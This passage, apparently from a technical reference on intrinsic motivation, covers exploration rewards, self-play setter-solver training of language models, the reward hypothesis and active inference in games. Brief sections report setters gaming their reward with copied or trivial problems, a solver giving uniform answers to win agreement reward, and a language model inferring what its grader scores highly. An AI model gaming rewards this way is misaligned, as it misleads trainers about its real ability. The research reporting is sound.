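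Empowerment ignores the colour but rewards control of the digit. The active display provides 1 bit of empowerment at every other step and the blank one provides none, so an agent that maximises empowerment always plays. This is less clearly a failure, because empowerment measures control, and the agent that plays keeps a working display that the other agent can only imitate on paper. The criterion of Viteri and colleagues counts knowledge but not control.

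Rewards for improvement can also fail to favour relevant information. Viteri and colleagues studied an ideal learner that earns reward by finding shorter descriptions of its history. One of two buttons reveals an unknown fact about the world as a 0 or a 1, and the other gives an irrelevant random digit. Whichever button the learner presses first, the digit it gives then repeats forever. A learner that does not know which button is which can compress either history equally well. So for at least one way of wiring the buttons, pressing the irrelevant one is among the best policies. The proof does not cover a learner that knows the wiring.

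### Rewards for changes in belief

Two other rewards do better because they depend on the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. Information gain rewards a fall in the entropy of those beliefs. The Brier reward adds up the squared changes in the probability of each world. Both lead the agent to inspect the alarm when the discount factor is below 1 or over any fixed number of steps.

Viteri and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of possible worlds that each have a positive starting probability, a policy that explores strictly better than another by their criterion earns strictly higher total information gain and Brier reward. Under the same conditions, if some policy can imitate every other, the policies with the highest total are exactly those that can. The proof uses the fact that the worlds' probabilities have a positive minimum, so a small average imitation error limits the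 error in each world. With four equally likely worlds, for example, an average error of 0.01 means an error of at most 0.04 in any one of them.

How a reward measures change matters. In another example, four unknown bits describe 16 possible worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once, while another reveals three one at a time and never reveals the fourth.

| Total reward without discounting | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
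|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |

A reward for the absolute change in probabilities favours learning less, because several small changes add up to more than one large change.

The result for finite sets does not extend to the alarm, which could ring at infinitely many times. Viteri and colleagues give the agent a starting belief of 1/2 that the alarm will never ring, 1/4 that it will ring at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that plays puts the chance of a later alarm at 1 in 1,025. Its uncertainty eventually disappears without inspection, so every policy earns the same undiscounted total of 2 bits. The imitation error remains 1/2 only because it is measured in the worst world, where the alarm rings after an improbably long delay. Someone who cares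 about average performance could reasonably say the agent has lost little except time.

Complete exploration is sometimes impossible. If there are two unknown bits and the agent can read only one, a policy that reads the first with probability s leaves an error of (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second, so no value of s makes both errors zero.

Viteri and colleagues also constructed a score, based directly on imitation errors, that rewards every improvement in exploration in any set of worlds. But no algorithm can compute such a score in general, and their results concern optimal policies, not agents that are still learning. An agent that restarts the machine many times during training may try both modes and learn things that its final policy would not reveal.

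A simplified score was tested on 22 small sets of worlds, with planning three steps ahead. It led to lower worst-case imitation error than the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. However, the comparison was designed after these cases had been examined. In an earlier benchmark, where the test was fixed in advance, the approach never beat the Brier reward.

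## Games in which one learner sets tasks for another

A curious controller looks for events that its model cannot predict. In a related family of games, one learner looks for tasks that another cannot yet do, and the second learner practises them. The designer wants the second learner to improve, so the payoffs must reward the first for setting useful tasks.

### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, built such a game inside a single agent with two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice controls the agent first, moves around, changes things and then stops. In one version of the game, Bob has to undo what Alice did. In the other, the environment resets and Bob has to repeat it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their payoffs, apart from a scaling constant, are:

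Alice's payoff = max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob's payoff = −t_B

If Bob does not finish before the episode reaches its limit of t_max steps, t_B counts as t_max − t_A.

Suppose Alice walks down a corridor, Bob has to walk back, and the limit is 30 steps. Bob returns directly from three steps away, wanders a little from five, and gets lost from six or more.

| Alice's steps | Bob's result | t_B | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
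|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | returns directly | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | returns slowly | 9 | 4 | −9 |
| 6 | fails | 24 | 18 | −24 |
| 12 | fails | 18 | 6 | −18 |

When Bob fails, Alice's reward is 30 − 2t_A, so the shortest task that Bob can't complete gives her the largest reward. Once Bob can return directly from six steps away, a six-step task gives her no reward, and she does best by walking seven steps. The tasks get harder as Bob improves, even though Alice is not told how good he is.

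Alice demonstrates each task by doing it, so every task is possible in the version where Bob repeats Alice's actions. The version where Bob undoes them requires an environment with reversible actions, because Bob could not restore a vase that Alice had broken.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that at equilibrium, Bob gets from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. Alice must earn nothing, because if Alice earned something on a task, Bob would be taking longer than Alice and could do better by matching Alice's speed. Bob also cannot be slow on a task that Alice never sets, because Alice could then earn something by setting it.

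The argument depends on a finite number of states, starting points that cover all of them, and actions with predictable effects. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp half the time, at random. If Alice's first press lights the lamp, she can stop there. Bob then needs two presses on average, so the task gives Alice an average reward of 1 however skilled Bob becomes (this reference's own calculation, ignoring the time limit). Asymmetric self-play can therefore reward noise, as prediction error does.

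In a corridor of 25 states, Bob learned to reach chosen targets about as well as an agent given a bonus for visiting rarely visited states. An Alice that moved at random helped at first but held Bob back later, because it never set long journeys. In a maze with a key, a door and a light switch, self-play also reduced the number of episodes Bob needed to learn to reach a flag. That count excludes the self-play episodes, on the grounds that they use no reward from the environment.

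### Paying a designer for regret

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) gave the task-setter more freedom. Their designer builds whole environments, for example by placing the walls, start and goal of a maze. It does not have to solve what it builds, so the game needs another way to discourage impossible mazes.

A purely hostile designer earns the negative of the solver's score. Its safest choice is to wall off the goal, which holds the solver's score at zero whatever the solver learns. The method of Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED, adds a second solver and pays the designer the gap between the two:

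regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train. The antagonist is on the designer's side, and both receive the regret as their reward, while the protagonist receives the negative of the regret. In the following example, a solver that reaches the goal scores 1 minus 0.01 for each step, and a solver that fails scores 0.

| Maze | Protagonist | Antagonist | Hostile designer earns | PAIRED designer earns |
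|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, 10 steps | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short detour, 20 steps | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long maze, 60 steps | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The PAIRED designer gets no reward for the walled-off goal because neither solver can reach it. It gets more reward for the short detour than for the long maze because the antagonist finishes the detour sooner. Like Alice, the designer gets the most reward by setting the easiest task that the antagonist can complete but the protagonist fails.

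Strictly, regret is the shortfall from the best achievable score, and the antagonist stands in for the best possible solver. If the designer and antagonist jointly play a best reply to the protagonist, and the protagonist plays a best reply to them, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The proof treats the designer and antagonist as one player, which makes the game two-player and zero-sum, and then applies the minimax theorem.

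If success and failure scores are far enough apart, and some policy can solve every solvable maze, then any policy that minimises worst-case regret also solves them all. Suppose that every success scores between 0.6 and 1 and every failure scores 0. Failing a solvable maze then gives a regret of at least 0.6, while solving it slowly gives at most 0.4.

The guarantee weakens if the designer and antagonist are each playing a best reply but could do better by changing strategies together. In that case, Dennis and colleagues show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. The protagonist can meet this condition in a maze that neither of them can solve. If such a maze is difficult rather than impossible, the designer still gets no reward for it and so has no incentive to choose it. Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium.

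In a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had trained on, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a hostile designer and 0% for agents trained in random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18% of trials, and the other agents never reached it.

### Language models as setter and solver

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to both write and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the other two. A Python interpreter computes the correct output and checks the solver's answer. It also runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ.

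The setter's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

setter's reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

Training began with one program, which returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score across coding and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the code checker so that the game could use ordinary mathematics questions. The setter and solver begin as copies of one model and train in turns. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. If p is the share of answers that match it, the setter earns:

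setter's reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

A further penalty discourages repetition. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match. After three rounds, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 49.9.

Later systems add information about which problems are worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave the setter mathematical statements that the solver had not yet proved and asked for simpler related ones. They checked the solver's attempts with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The setter's reward was (1 − s) × g, where g is the score that a third copy of the model, the guide, gave the new problem for relevance and clarity. The setter received no reward for problems that the solver never solved or for the easiest 30% of each batch.

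After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the 3,323 target statements than a related 671-billion-parameter model proved with four attempts at each statement. Because the smaller model had far more attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is a better comparison. Reinforcement learning left 1,346 statements unproved after 4 million attempts, and self-play proved almost 10% of those in 8 million attempts.

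*CompassPlay*, published in September 2026, starts from the objection that two equally hard problems can teach different amounts. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a problem for changing the solver in a useful direction. A gradient is the list of small adjustments to a model's parameters that would most quickly change its error on some problem. The setter's reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradient for the new problem and the gradient for a set of reference problems:

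setter's reward = g_new · g_ref / (‖g_new‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The score is 1 when practising the new problem would adjust the solver exactly as practising the reference problems would, and 0 when the two adjustments have nothing in common. It estimates learning progress, which Schmidhuber's improvement reward is also meant to measure, without training the solver on every candidate problem.

### What the setter's motive contributes

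A solver can improve because the setter learns to choose good problems, or just because the solver gets a lot of practice. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, training only the solver gave an average score of 45.4, and training the setter as well gave 46.8. In one by Huang and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.0 with an untrained setter and 49.9 with a trained one, but for an 8-billion-parameter model the difference was only 1.6 points.

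*CompassPlay* repeated the comparison with the reward from *Absolute Zero*. On mathematics, a single run that trained only the solver reached 48.0, while three runs that also trained the setter averaged 47.7. The gradient reward raised the average to 50.4, though its three runs had a standard deviation of 2.9. On coding, its 1.5-point gain over the earlier reward was smaller but more consistent. Most of the improvement in these systems therefore seems to come from practice on checked problems, and the evidence that the setter's particular motive matters is weaker.

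A motive based only on difficulty can also do harm in a long training run. Without the guide, Bailey and colleagues' setter learned to write statements with long strings of alternatives joined by "or", which made up more than 80% of its output. The solver could prove many of them, but they did not help it with the targets. When the setter was also not shown the unsolved statements, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The guide made a small difference to the final result. The solver proved an estimated 67.1% of targets with it and 65.5% without it.

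Other setters have found different shortcuts:

- In one version of *CompassPlay*, the setter saw the theorem whose proof supplied the reference gradient. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible problems were near-copies of that theorem. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.
- *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) has a model insert bugs into software and then repair them. With a plain prompt, the bugs collapsed into superficial one-line changes.
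- *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of a setter's questions stopped growing early in training, at about the time that solvers stop improving. Standard measures of varied wording missed this.

The solver can also cause a breakdown. Bailey and colleagues tried a training method that made the solver give nearly the same answer each time it tried a given problem. It then solved each problem either every time or never. Both outcomes give the setter no reward, and the setter stopped learning.

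### The shape of the setter's reward

Atkinson's curve, P(1 − P), and Merrick and Shafi's perceived value, I_max − |I − I\*|, each have a single peak. The table compares both with the two simplest rewards for a setter. For perceived value, the incentive I is the solve rate, I\* is 0.5 and I_max is 1.

| Solve rate | Atkinson | Merrick and Shafi, I\* = 0.5 | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
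| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The reward in *R-Zero* is twice Merrick and Shafi's value, minus 1. Doubling a payoff and subtracting a constant does not change a player's preferences, so the setter in *R-Zero* is an agent with I\* = 0.5 on a scale of solve rates. Atkinson's curve ranks the solve rates in the same order, but its peak is rounded where the other two have a sharp point. This difference can change a setter's choice when solve rates are uncertain. A setter with the reward from *R-Zero* is indifferent between a problem with a known solve rate of 0.25 and one whose rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, while a setter with Atkinson's curve prefers the problem with the known rate.

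Atkinson's formula, p(1 − p), also appears in Huang and colleagues' justification for their reward. They cite a result that the distance between the solver's current policy and an optimal one is at least p(1 − p) divided by a constant. Here p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, whereas Atkinson derived it by multiplying the chance of success by its appeal. The cited result gives only a minimum distance, so it does not show that a solver learns most when p is 1/2.

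*Absolute Zero* does not fit the pattern as neatly. Its reward is Atkinson's incentive of success, 1 − P, with the impossible problems cut off, so the setter prefers problems that the solver almost always fails. But the setter sees only a limited number of attempts. If the solver makes n attempts at a problem with a true solve rate of p, the reward averages 1 − p, minus 1 for each time that all n attempts fail:

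average reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With two attempts, the reward equals p(1 − p), which is Atkinson's curve. With eight attempts, it peaks at a solve rate of about 0.26 (this reference's own calculation). The measurement therefore gives the reward a single smooth peak, which moves towards harder problems as the number of attempts grows.

The regret estimate in PAIRED can follow the same curve. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues estimate regret as the antagonist's best score over n attempts minus the protagonist's average score. If both solvers succeed with probability p on each attempt and a success scores 1, the expected estimate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p, which is the formula above. The designer then gets the most reward for moderately hard mazes, even when the two solvers are equally good and the true gap between them is zero.

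The setter's preference has the same shape as that of Atkinson's ring-tosser, but the ring-tosser chooses a distance and then throws, while the setter chooses a difficulty for another learner. The setter's preferred solve rate stays fixed as the solver improves, so the problems have to get harder. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) reports this effect in agents that search for information. The setter's reward rose at first and then fell to a lower, steady level, as questions that had been moderately difficult became easy.

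A solve rate also doesn't measure what a problem teaches. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticizes the reward in *R-Zero* for measuring how confused the solver is. A question can confuse the solver without giving it practice in the skill the designer wants, such as using a tool.

### Whether the solver needs an outside reward

Descriptions of these systems emphasise that they learn without human data or supervision. The setter's reward is intrinsic in the sense used for curiosity, because the setter earns less for the same problem once the solver has learned it. The solver's reward in *Absolute Zero* is external, although the model invents the problems. Python's output determines whether an answer is correct and earns 1, and neither player can change that output.

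*R-Zero* replaces the checker with a vote, which can pick a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is 15, but five of ten answers are 12, four are 15, and one is 20. The setter gets the highest possible reward, and the solver trains towards 12. Huang and colleagues compared the official answers with those of GPT-4o, a stronger model, and found that 79% were correct in the first round but only 63% in the third. The solver's mathematics score fell in the fourth round. Wrong answers may not be the only cause, since the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its official answers were still correct.

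In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated two uses of an outside checker: filtering the problems that enter the training set and deciding which answers earn a reward. Their solver predicted the output of Python programs and started with an accuracy of 0.14. The filter admitted a program only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice.

| Solver earns reward for | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
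|---|---|---|
| Matching Python's output | 0.71 | below 0.01 |
| Agreeing with its own other answers | 0.67 | below 0.01 |

With the filter, the solver learned almost as well from agreement among its own answers as from the true outputs. In one of these runs, the setter's reward did not use the true outputs either. Training therefore required an outside check on the problems but not an outside reward.

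Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. A solver rewarded for the true output also failed, because the setter wrote programs whose output depended on incidental details, such as the order in which Python stores a set, so there was no stable answer to learn. In a simpler programming language, where every program has only one output, this second failure disappeared and the solver stayed near its starting accuracy.

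Letting a small share of bad programs through the filter harms training before it shows up in test accuracy. When Pu and colleagues admitted 5% of the programs that the filter should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the separate test problems did not collapse until the filter admitted a much larger share.

People also contribute before training starts. The models in *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* had already learned from huge amounts of human writing. Bailey and colleagues supplied target theorems and revised the guide's instructions by hand after reading the problems it let through. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses less human material. Its generator and learner train on no natural data, and the generator searches among all possible computer programs for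 ones whose output would be useful training data. The learner's predictions of several kinds of natural data still improved steadily as the researchers used more computation for self-play.

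## How these agents differ from reward-driven agents

Most of the agents described so far learn by maximising a number, whether it measures payoff, surprise or the difficulty of a task. Calling an agent reward-driven can mean that its reward comes from outside it, that reward trained it, or that it wants reward. These are separate claims, so the fact that an agent learns by maximising a number does not establish all three, or show that intrinsic motivation is only a name for an unusual reward.

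### Three claims about reward

An agent "wants reward", in the sense used here, if it represents the reward in some way and acts differently when its beliefs about the reward change. The three claims come apart in practice:

| Agent | Does its reward come from outside? | Did reward train it? | Does it want reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner that looks up the payoffs and picks the best plan | Yes | No | Yes |
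| A can-collecting robot that has finished learning | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Schmidhuber's curious controller | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A language model that works out what its grader will score highly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Training makes actions that led to reward more frequent. In the can-collecting robot, it may produce only a rule such as "if there is a can in view, go to it", which contains no reference to reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, discusses rules of this kind, which gain or lose influence through selection. One example is a robot's rule to grab whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view.

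A trained agent can also pursue something that only coincided with the reward during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right rather than to pursue the coin or the reward.

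### The collapse argument

The case for treating every motive as a reward can be set out in four steps:

1. Every learning agent maximises some number.
2. Whatever number a learning agent maximises is its reward.
3. An intrinsic motive affects the agent only through that number.
4. So an intrinsic motive is just another reward, and an intrinsically motivated agent is a reward-driven agent.

The first premise holds for nearly all the agents covered so far, although active inference is said to work without reward. The second is a definition that anyone may adopt, but it makes "this agent maximises reward" true of every learning agent, so the statement can no longer be used to predict what an agent will do. The third premise is true of these agents, but also of most programs.

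The conclusion does not follow, because it uses "reward" in a narrower sense than the premises do. In the second premise, "reward" means any number that an agent maximises. The conclusion is about reward-driven agents in the sense that makes the contrast interesting, namely agents that maximise a reward whose amount the environment or the designer has fixed.

Singh, Barto and Chentanez accepted much of the argument in an earlier paper from 2004, also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They divided an animal or robot into a decision-maker and an "internal environment", which includes whatever computes the reward. In this division, all reward reaches the decision-maker from outside, as in Sutton and Barto's convention, but rewards differ in whether the internal or the external environment determines their amount. In the paper's simulated playroom, an unexpected change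 in light or sound earned the agent a reward that shrank as the agent learned to predict the change. This reward comes from inside the robot but outside the decision-maker, so whether it "comes from outside" depends on where one draws the boundary.

Wherever the boundary is drawn, outside and intrinsic rewards depend on different things. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that an outside reward depends on the state, the action and the next state, while an intrinsic reward can also depend on the agent's own model of the world. Suppose two agents press the button that always lights the lamp. The one that has never pressed it before gets an error reward of 0.25, and the one that has pressed it ten times gets almost nothing, so neither reward can be worked out from the button and the lamp alone.

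Some motives, however, fail that test. Latyshev and Panov put empowerment in a separate group because it measures a property of the surroundings and does not compare the agent's model with anything. Once the agent's model is accurate, each state has a fixed empowerment, which a designer could write as an ordinary reward. The same is true of Merrick and Shafi's players. A payoff of 3 has the same perceived value to a player with I\* = 3.2 however often the player has received it, so the perceived game is an ordinary game with different numbers. The collapse argument holds for these agents, although they still behave differently from agents that maximise the original payoff.

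A defender of the argument can try to account for curiosity by treating the agent's knowledge as part of the state. The reward for pressing the button is then a fixed function of the lamp, the button and the current forecast. This works mathematically, but nobody can then define the task without first specifying the learner, and two learners in the same room no longer have the same task.

### What a reward can express

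Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If that were always true, the collapse argument would work without stretching the meaning of "reward". Zahavy and colleagues found one exception, the goal of visiting everything evenly, and two other papers describe the hypothesis's limits more generally.

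In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a designer can specify with a reward that depends only on the current state and action. They considered tasks described as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. They proved that each type includes some tasks that no such reward can specify.

One of their examples is the task "always go in the same direction". A version with two rooms shows why a reward can't express it. Each room has a left and a right button, and the designer will accept only an agent that always presses left or one that always presses right. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both buttons are optimal in each room. An agent that presses left in one room and right in the other is therefore also optimal, although the designer would not accept it. A reward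 can express the task if the state includes the last button pressed, because the designer can then reward repetition.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling and colleagues proved that an agent's preferences among possible histories can be represented by a sum of rewards, with some discounting, if and only if they satisfy five conditions. Four are the standard conditions for maximising an expected utility. A taste for novelty violates the fifth, which concerns time.

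Take a museum visitor who gains one point for each different painting seen, and offer the visitor two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First toss | Painting X, then X again | Painting Y | 1 |
| Second toss | Painting X, then Y | Painting X | 1.5 |

Each toss contains two sightings of X and one of Y, spread over equally likely outcomes. If each sighting of X earned one fixed reward, each sighting of Y earned another, and later rewards were not discounted, the two tosses would be worth the same. The visitor, however, prefers the second. Discounting changes the odds at which the two tosses should be equal, but no discount factor makes them equal for this visitor (this reference's own calculation).

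A richer description of the state solves this problem too. If "X for the first time" and "X again" count as different observations, a fixed reward can assign 1 to the first and 0 to the second. Whether a reward can express a motive therefore always depends on how much of the past, and of the agent, the state includes. Many of these motives, including the visitor's, can be written as rewards if the state is complete enough, but some cannot if the state is the one an experimenter would naturally write down.

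### Tests that tell the agents apart

These differences affect behaviour. Suppose an agent can pull a left lever, which pays 3 coins, or a right lever, which pays 4. The table compares a payoff maximiser, an agent with I\* = 3.2 coins, and a curious agent that is rewarded for its errors in predicting the payout. All three keep learning throughout.

| Test | Payoff maximiser | I\* = 3.2 | Curious agent |
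|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays 3, right pays 4 | Right | Left | Both, until it can predict them |
| Raise right to 10 | Right | Left | Right, until it expects 10 |
| Remove both payoffs | No preference | No preference | Both, until it expects nothing |
| Repeat the same payoffs many times | Still right | Still left | Loses interest |
| Make left pay 1 or 5 at random | Right | Switches to right | Left, for as long as the noise lasts |

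The first two agents differ most clearly when the right lever's payoff rises to 10, because 10 is 6.8 away from the I\* of 3.2 and the lever becomes much less attractive to the I\* agent. Noise also affects this agent because it moves the left lever's payoffs further from I\*. The left lever still pays 3 on average, but its payoffs of 1 and 5 are 2.2 and 1.8 away from I\*, an average of 2, while the right lever's original payoff of 4 is only 0.8 away. A curious agent that earned reward for improving its forecasts would lose interest in the left lever after learning the odds.

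Removing the payoff is in effect the free-choice procedure. Like the payoff maximiser, the I\* agent fails this test, because two levers with zero payoff are equally far from 3.2. Only the curious agent is intrinsically motivated by this standard, and it too stops once there is nothing left to learn.

The test can mislead if the agent has stopped learning. A trained policy keeps doing what once earned reward, so a robot may keep pulling a lever long after the lever stops producing reward. An observer could wrongly conclude that the robot is intrinsically motivated to pull it. The agents need enough time to adjust, and even then a slow learner can appear intrinsically motivated.

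Repetition can also make a reward-driven agent lose interest in food, if its reward depends on how full it is. Changing the lever's colour or sound without changing its payoff would help distinguish this from a curious agent's loss of interest. The surprise would bring a curious agent back, provided it also predicts colours and sounds, but would not bring back an agent that is full.

Combining reward and novelty seeking can produce behavior that neither motive produces alone. *Unstable Dynamics of Adaptation in Unknown Environment due to Novelty Seeking* (2013) models a single learner with one channel for reward and another for attraction to new actions. At intermediate levels of novelty seeking, the learner's choice probabilities oscillate. An experimenter might mistakenly attribute these oscillations to changing payoffs rather than to the learner itself.

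### When the payoffs change scale

Merrick and Shafi's model makes a definite prediction about higher payoffs only if it specifies how I\* responds to a change in scale. In the 4-3-2-1 Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with I\* = 3.2 cooperates with a cooperator. If the temptation payoff T rises from 4 to 10, whether that player still cooperates depends on whether I\* stays at 3.2 or rises with the scale.

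I\* might be an absolute level, such as a sum of money that feels about right, in which case it stays at 3.2. Or it might be a position within the range of payoffs on offer. In the original game, 3.2 lies 73% of the way from the lowest payoff to the highest, so with payoffs from 1 to 10, I\* would be 7.6.

| | T = 4, I\* = 3.2 | T = 10, I\* = 3.2 | T = 10, I\* = 7.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T′ | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
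| R′ | 3.8 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| P′ | 2.8 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| S′ | 1.8 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Best reply to C | C | C | D |
| Best reply to D | D | D | D |

If I\* is absolute, a larger temptation payoff T makes defection less attractive. The player now cooperates if the other is at least about 13% likely to cooperate, down from 62.5%. If I\* is relative, raising T above about 5.3 (this reference's own calculation) restores the order of perceived values T′ > R′ > P′ > S′, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma again. The formula doesn't specify whether I\* is absolute or relative, so the same model can predict either more cooperation or none.

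Merrick and Shafi's practice suggests the relative reading. Their motive profiles use an incentive scale from 0 to 1, and they assume that I\* lies between the lowest and highest payoffs of each game they study. Merrick's common-pool simulations used I\* values in the hundreds because the payoffs were larger.

The relative reading also fits better with ordinary game theory, where adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing. Adding 10 to each payoff in the dilemma makes them 14, 13, 12 and 11. A relative I\* moves to 13.2, and the player behaves as before. An absolute I\* stays at 3.2, below every payoff, so the player wants the lowest one available and cooperates with everybody.

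But under the relative reading, adding an action that nobody ever takes can change a player's preferences. If the original game gains a third action of this kind, with a possible payoff of 100, the player's I\* rises to 73.6, and a player who preferred 3 to 4 now prefers 4 to 3. An experimenter could decide between the readings by giving the same people several versions of the dilemma with different values of T, and then shifting every payoff by the same amount.

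### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, poses a harder problem for the collapse argument because it has no separate reward. The agent has beliefs about how its observations arise, and its preferences are a probability distribution over observations. It chooses actions it expects to bring preferred observations and reduce its uncertainty. The theory combines these two aims into one quantity, expected free energy, which the agent tries to minimize.

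Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, applied the theory to repeated games. Each agent keeps a separate estimate of how likely each other player is to cooperate, without knowing the others' payoffs. To give the agents preferences, the researchers convert the payoffs into probabilities:

preferred probability of an outcome = e^payoff / (sum of e^payoff over all outcomes)

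With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the preferred probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The agent scores an action by the expected logarithm of these probabilities. The logarithm undoes the exponential that converted payoffs into probabilities, so each outcome's score is its payoff minus a constant, here 4.44. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that this part of the calculation is equivalent to expected utility. Replacing reward with preferences therefore changes only the notation here, not the agent's behaviour.

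The other terms in the calculation do change the agent's behaviour. The agent adds a value for each action's salience, which in these games is its uncertainty about what the others will do if it takes that action. Another term, novelty, raises the value of actions that the agent expects to change its model of the others.

In Leader, for example, a pedestrian at the turnstile is sure that if she waits, the other will walk, giving her 3. If she walks, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will wait, giving her 4, and a 40% chance that they will collide, giving her 1. This calculation is this reference's own and leaves out novelty.

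| Action | Expected payoff | Uncertainty about the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Walk | 2.8 | 0.67 | 3.47 |

A payoff maximiser waits, while an agent that uses these totals walks. If every payoff were four times as large, the expected payoff from walking would be 0.8 lower than from waiting. That difference is more than the uncertainty is worth, so both agents would wait. The behaviour of agents that use these totals therefore depends on the scale of the payoffs, but adding a constant to every payoff does not change it.

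In games like these, the two terms together measure how closely the outcomes an agent predicts match the frequencies it prefers. By the same arithmetic, the pedestrian would therefore rather walk when the other waits 95% of the time (3.85 + 0.20 = 4.05) than when the other is certain to wait (4.00). A payoff maximiser would not, because the uncertainty only adds a chance of collision.

The model also has a version of the noisy TV problem. Active inference normally subtracts randomness that the agent knows it cannot resolve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that players do exactly what they intend, which sets this correction to zero. If another player responds to one of the agent's actions by flipping a coin, that action's salience stays at 0.69 however long they play.

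In the researchers' simulations, pairs of agents played 500 rounds of one game and then 500 of a Stag Hunt. The researchers call the first game Chicken, but its printed payoffs (S = 3, R = 2) are those of Leader. In the run described in detail, one agent came to defect and the other to cooperate. When the game changed, they swapped roles because each responded to what the other had been doing. After a period of confusion, they settled on mostly cooperating.

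In groups of three, all the agents ended up cooperating in all 50 runs when a hunt needed only two hunters, but none cooperated when it needed all three. Groups that played the two-hunter version first tended to keep cooperating when the three-hunter version began.

These results show that active inference agents can learn to coordinate, but not that the information terms are responsible. An ordinary learner that expected its partner to keep acting as before would also swap roles when the Stag Hunt began, because the best reply in that game is to match the partner's move. The experiments don't include a comparison with agents that lack salience and novelty, which would show whether those terms are responsible.

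Hyland's (2026) Oxford thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, develops a related idea for agents with limited capacity to think. These agents trade off higher utility against the mental effort of departing from their prior beliefs and habits. Hyland argues that this trade-off helps explain curiosity, as well as confirmation bias and motivated reasoning. Hyland extends the model to several agents who cannot observe everything, using a free-energy equilibrium that replaces the Nash equilibrium for players who are not perfectly rational.

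In a simple version of the trade-off, the probability of each action is proportional to its habitual probability times e^(β × expected payoff), where β measures how far payoff can override habit. In the 4-3-2-1 Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always pays 1 more than cooperating. A player who habitually cooperates 90% of the time then cooperates 77% of the time when β = 1, but only 6% when β = 5 (this reference's own calculation). Two such players with β = 1 mostly cooperate, even though both know that defecting pays more.

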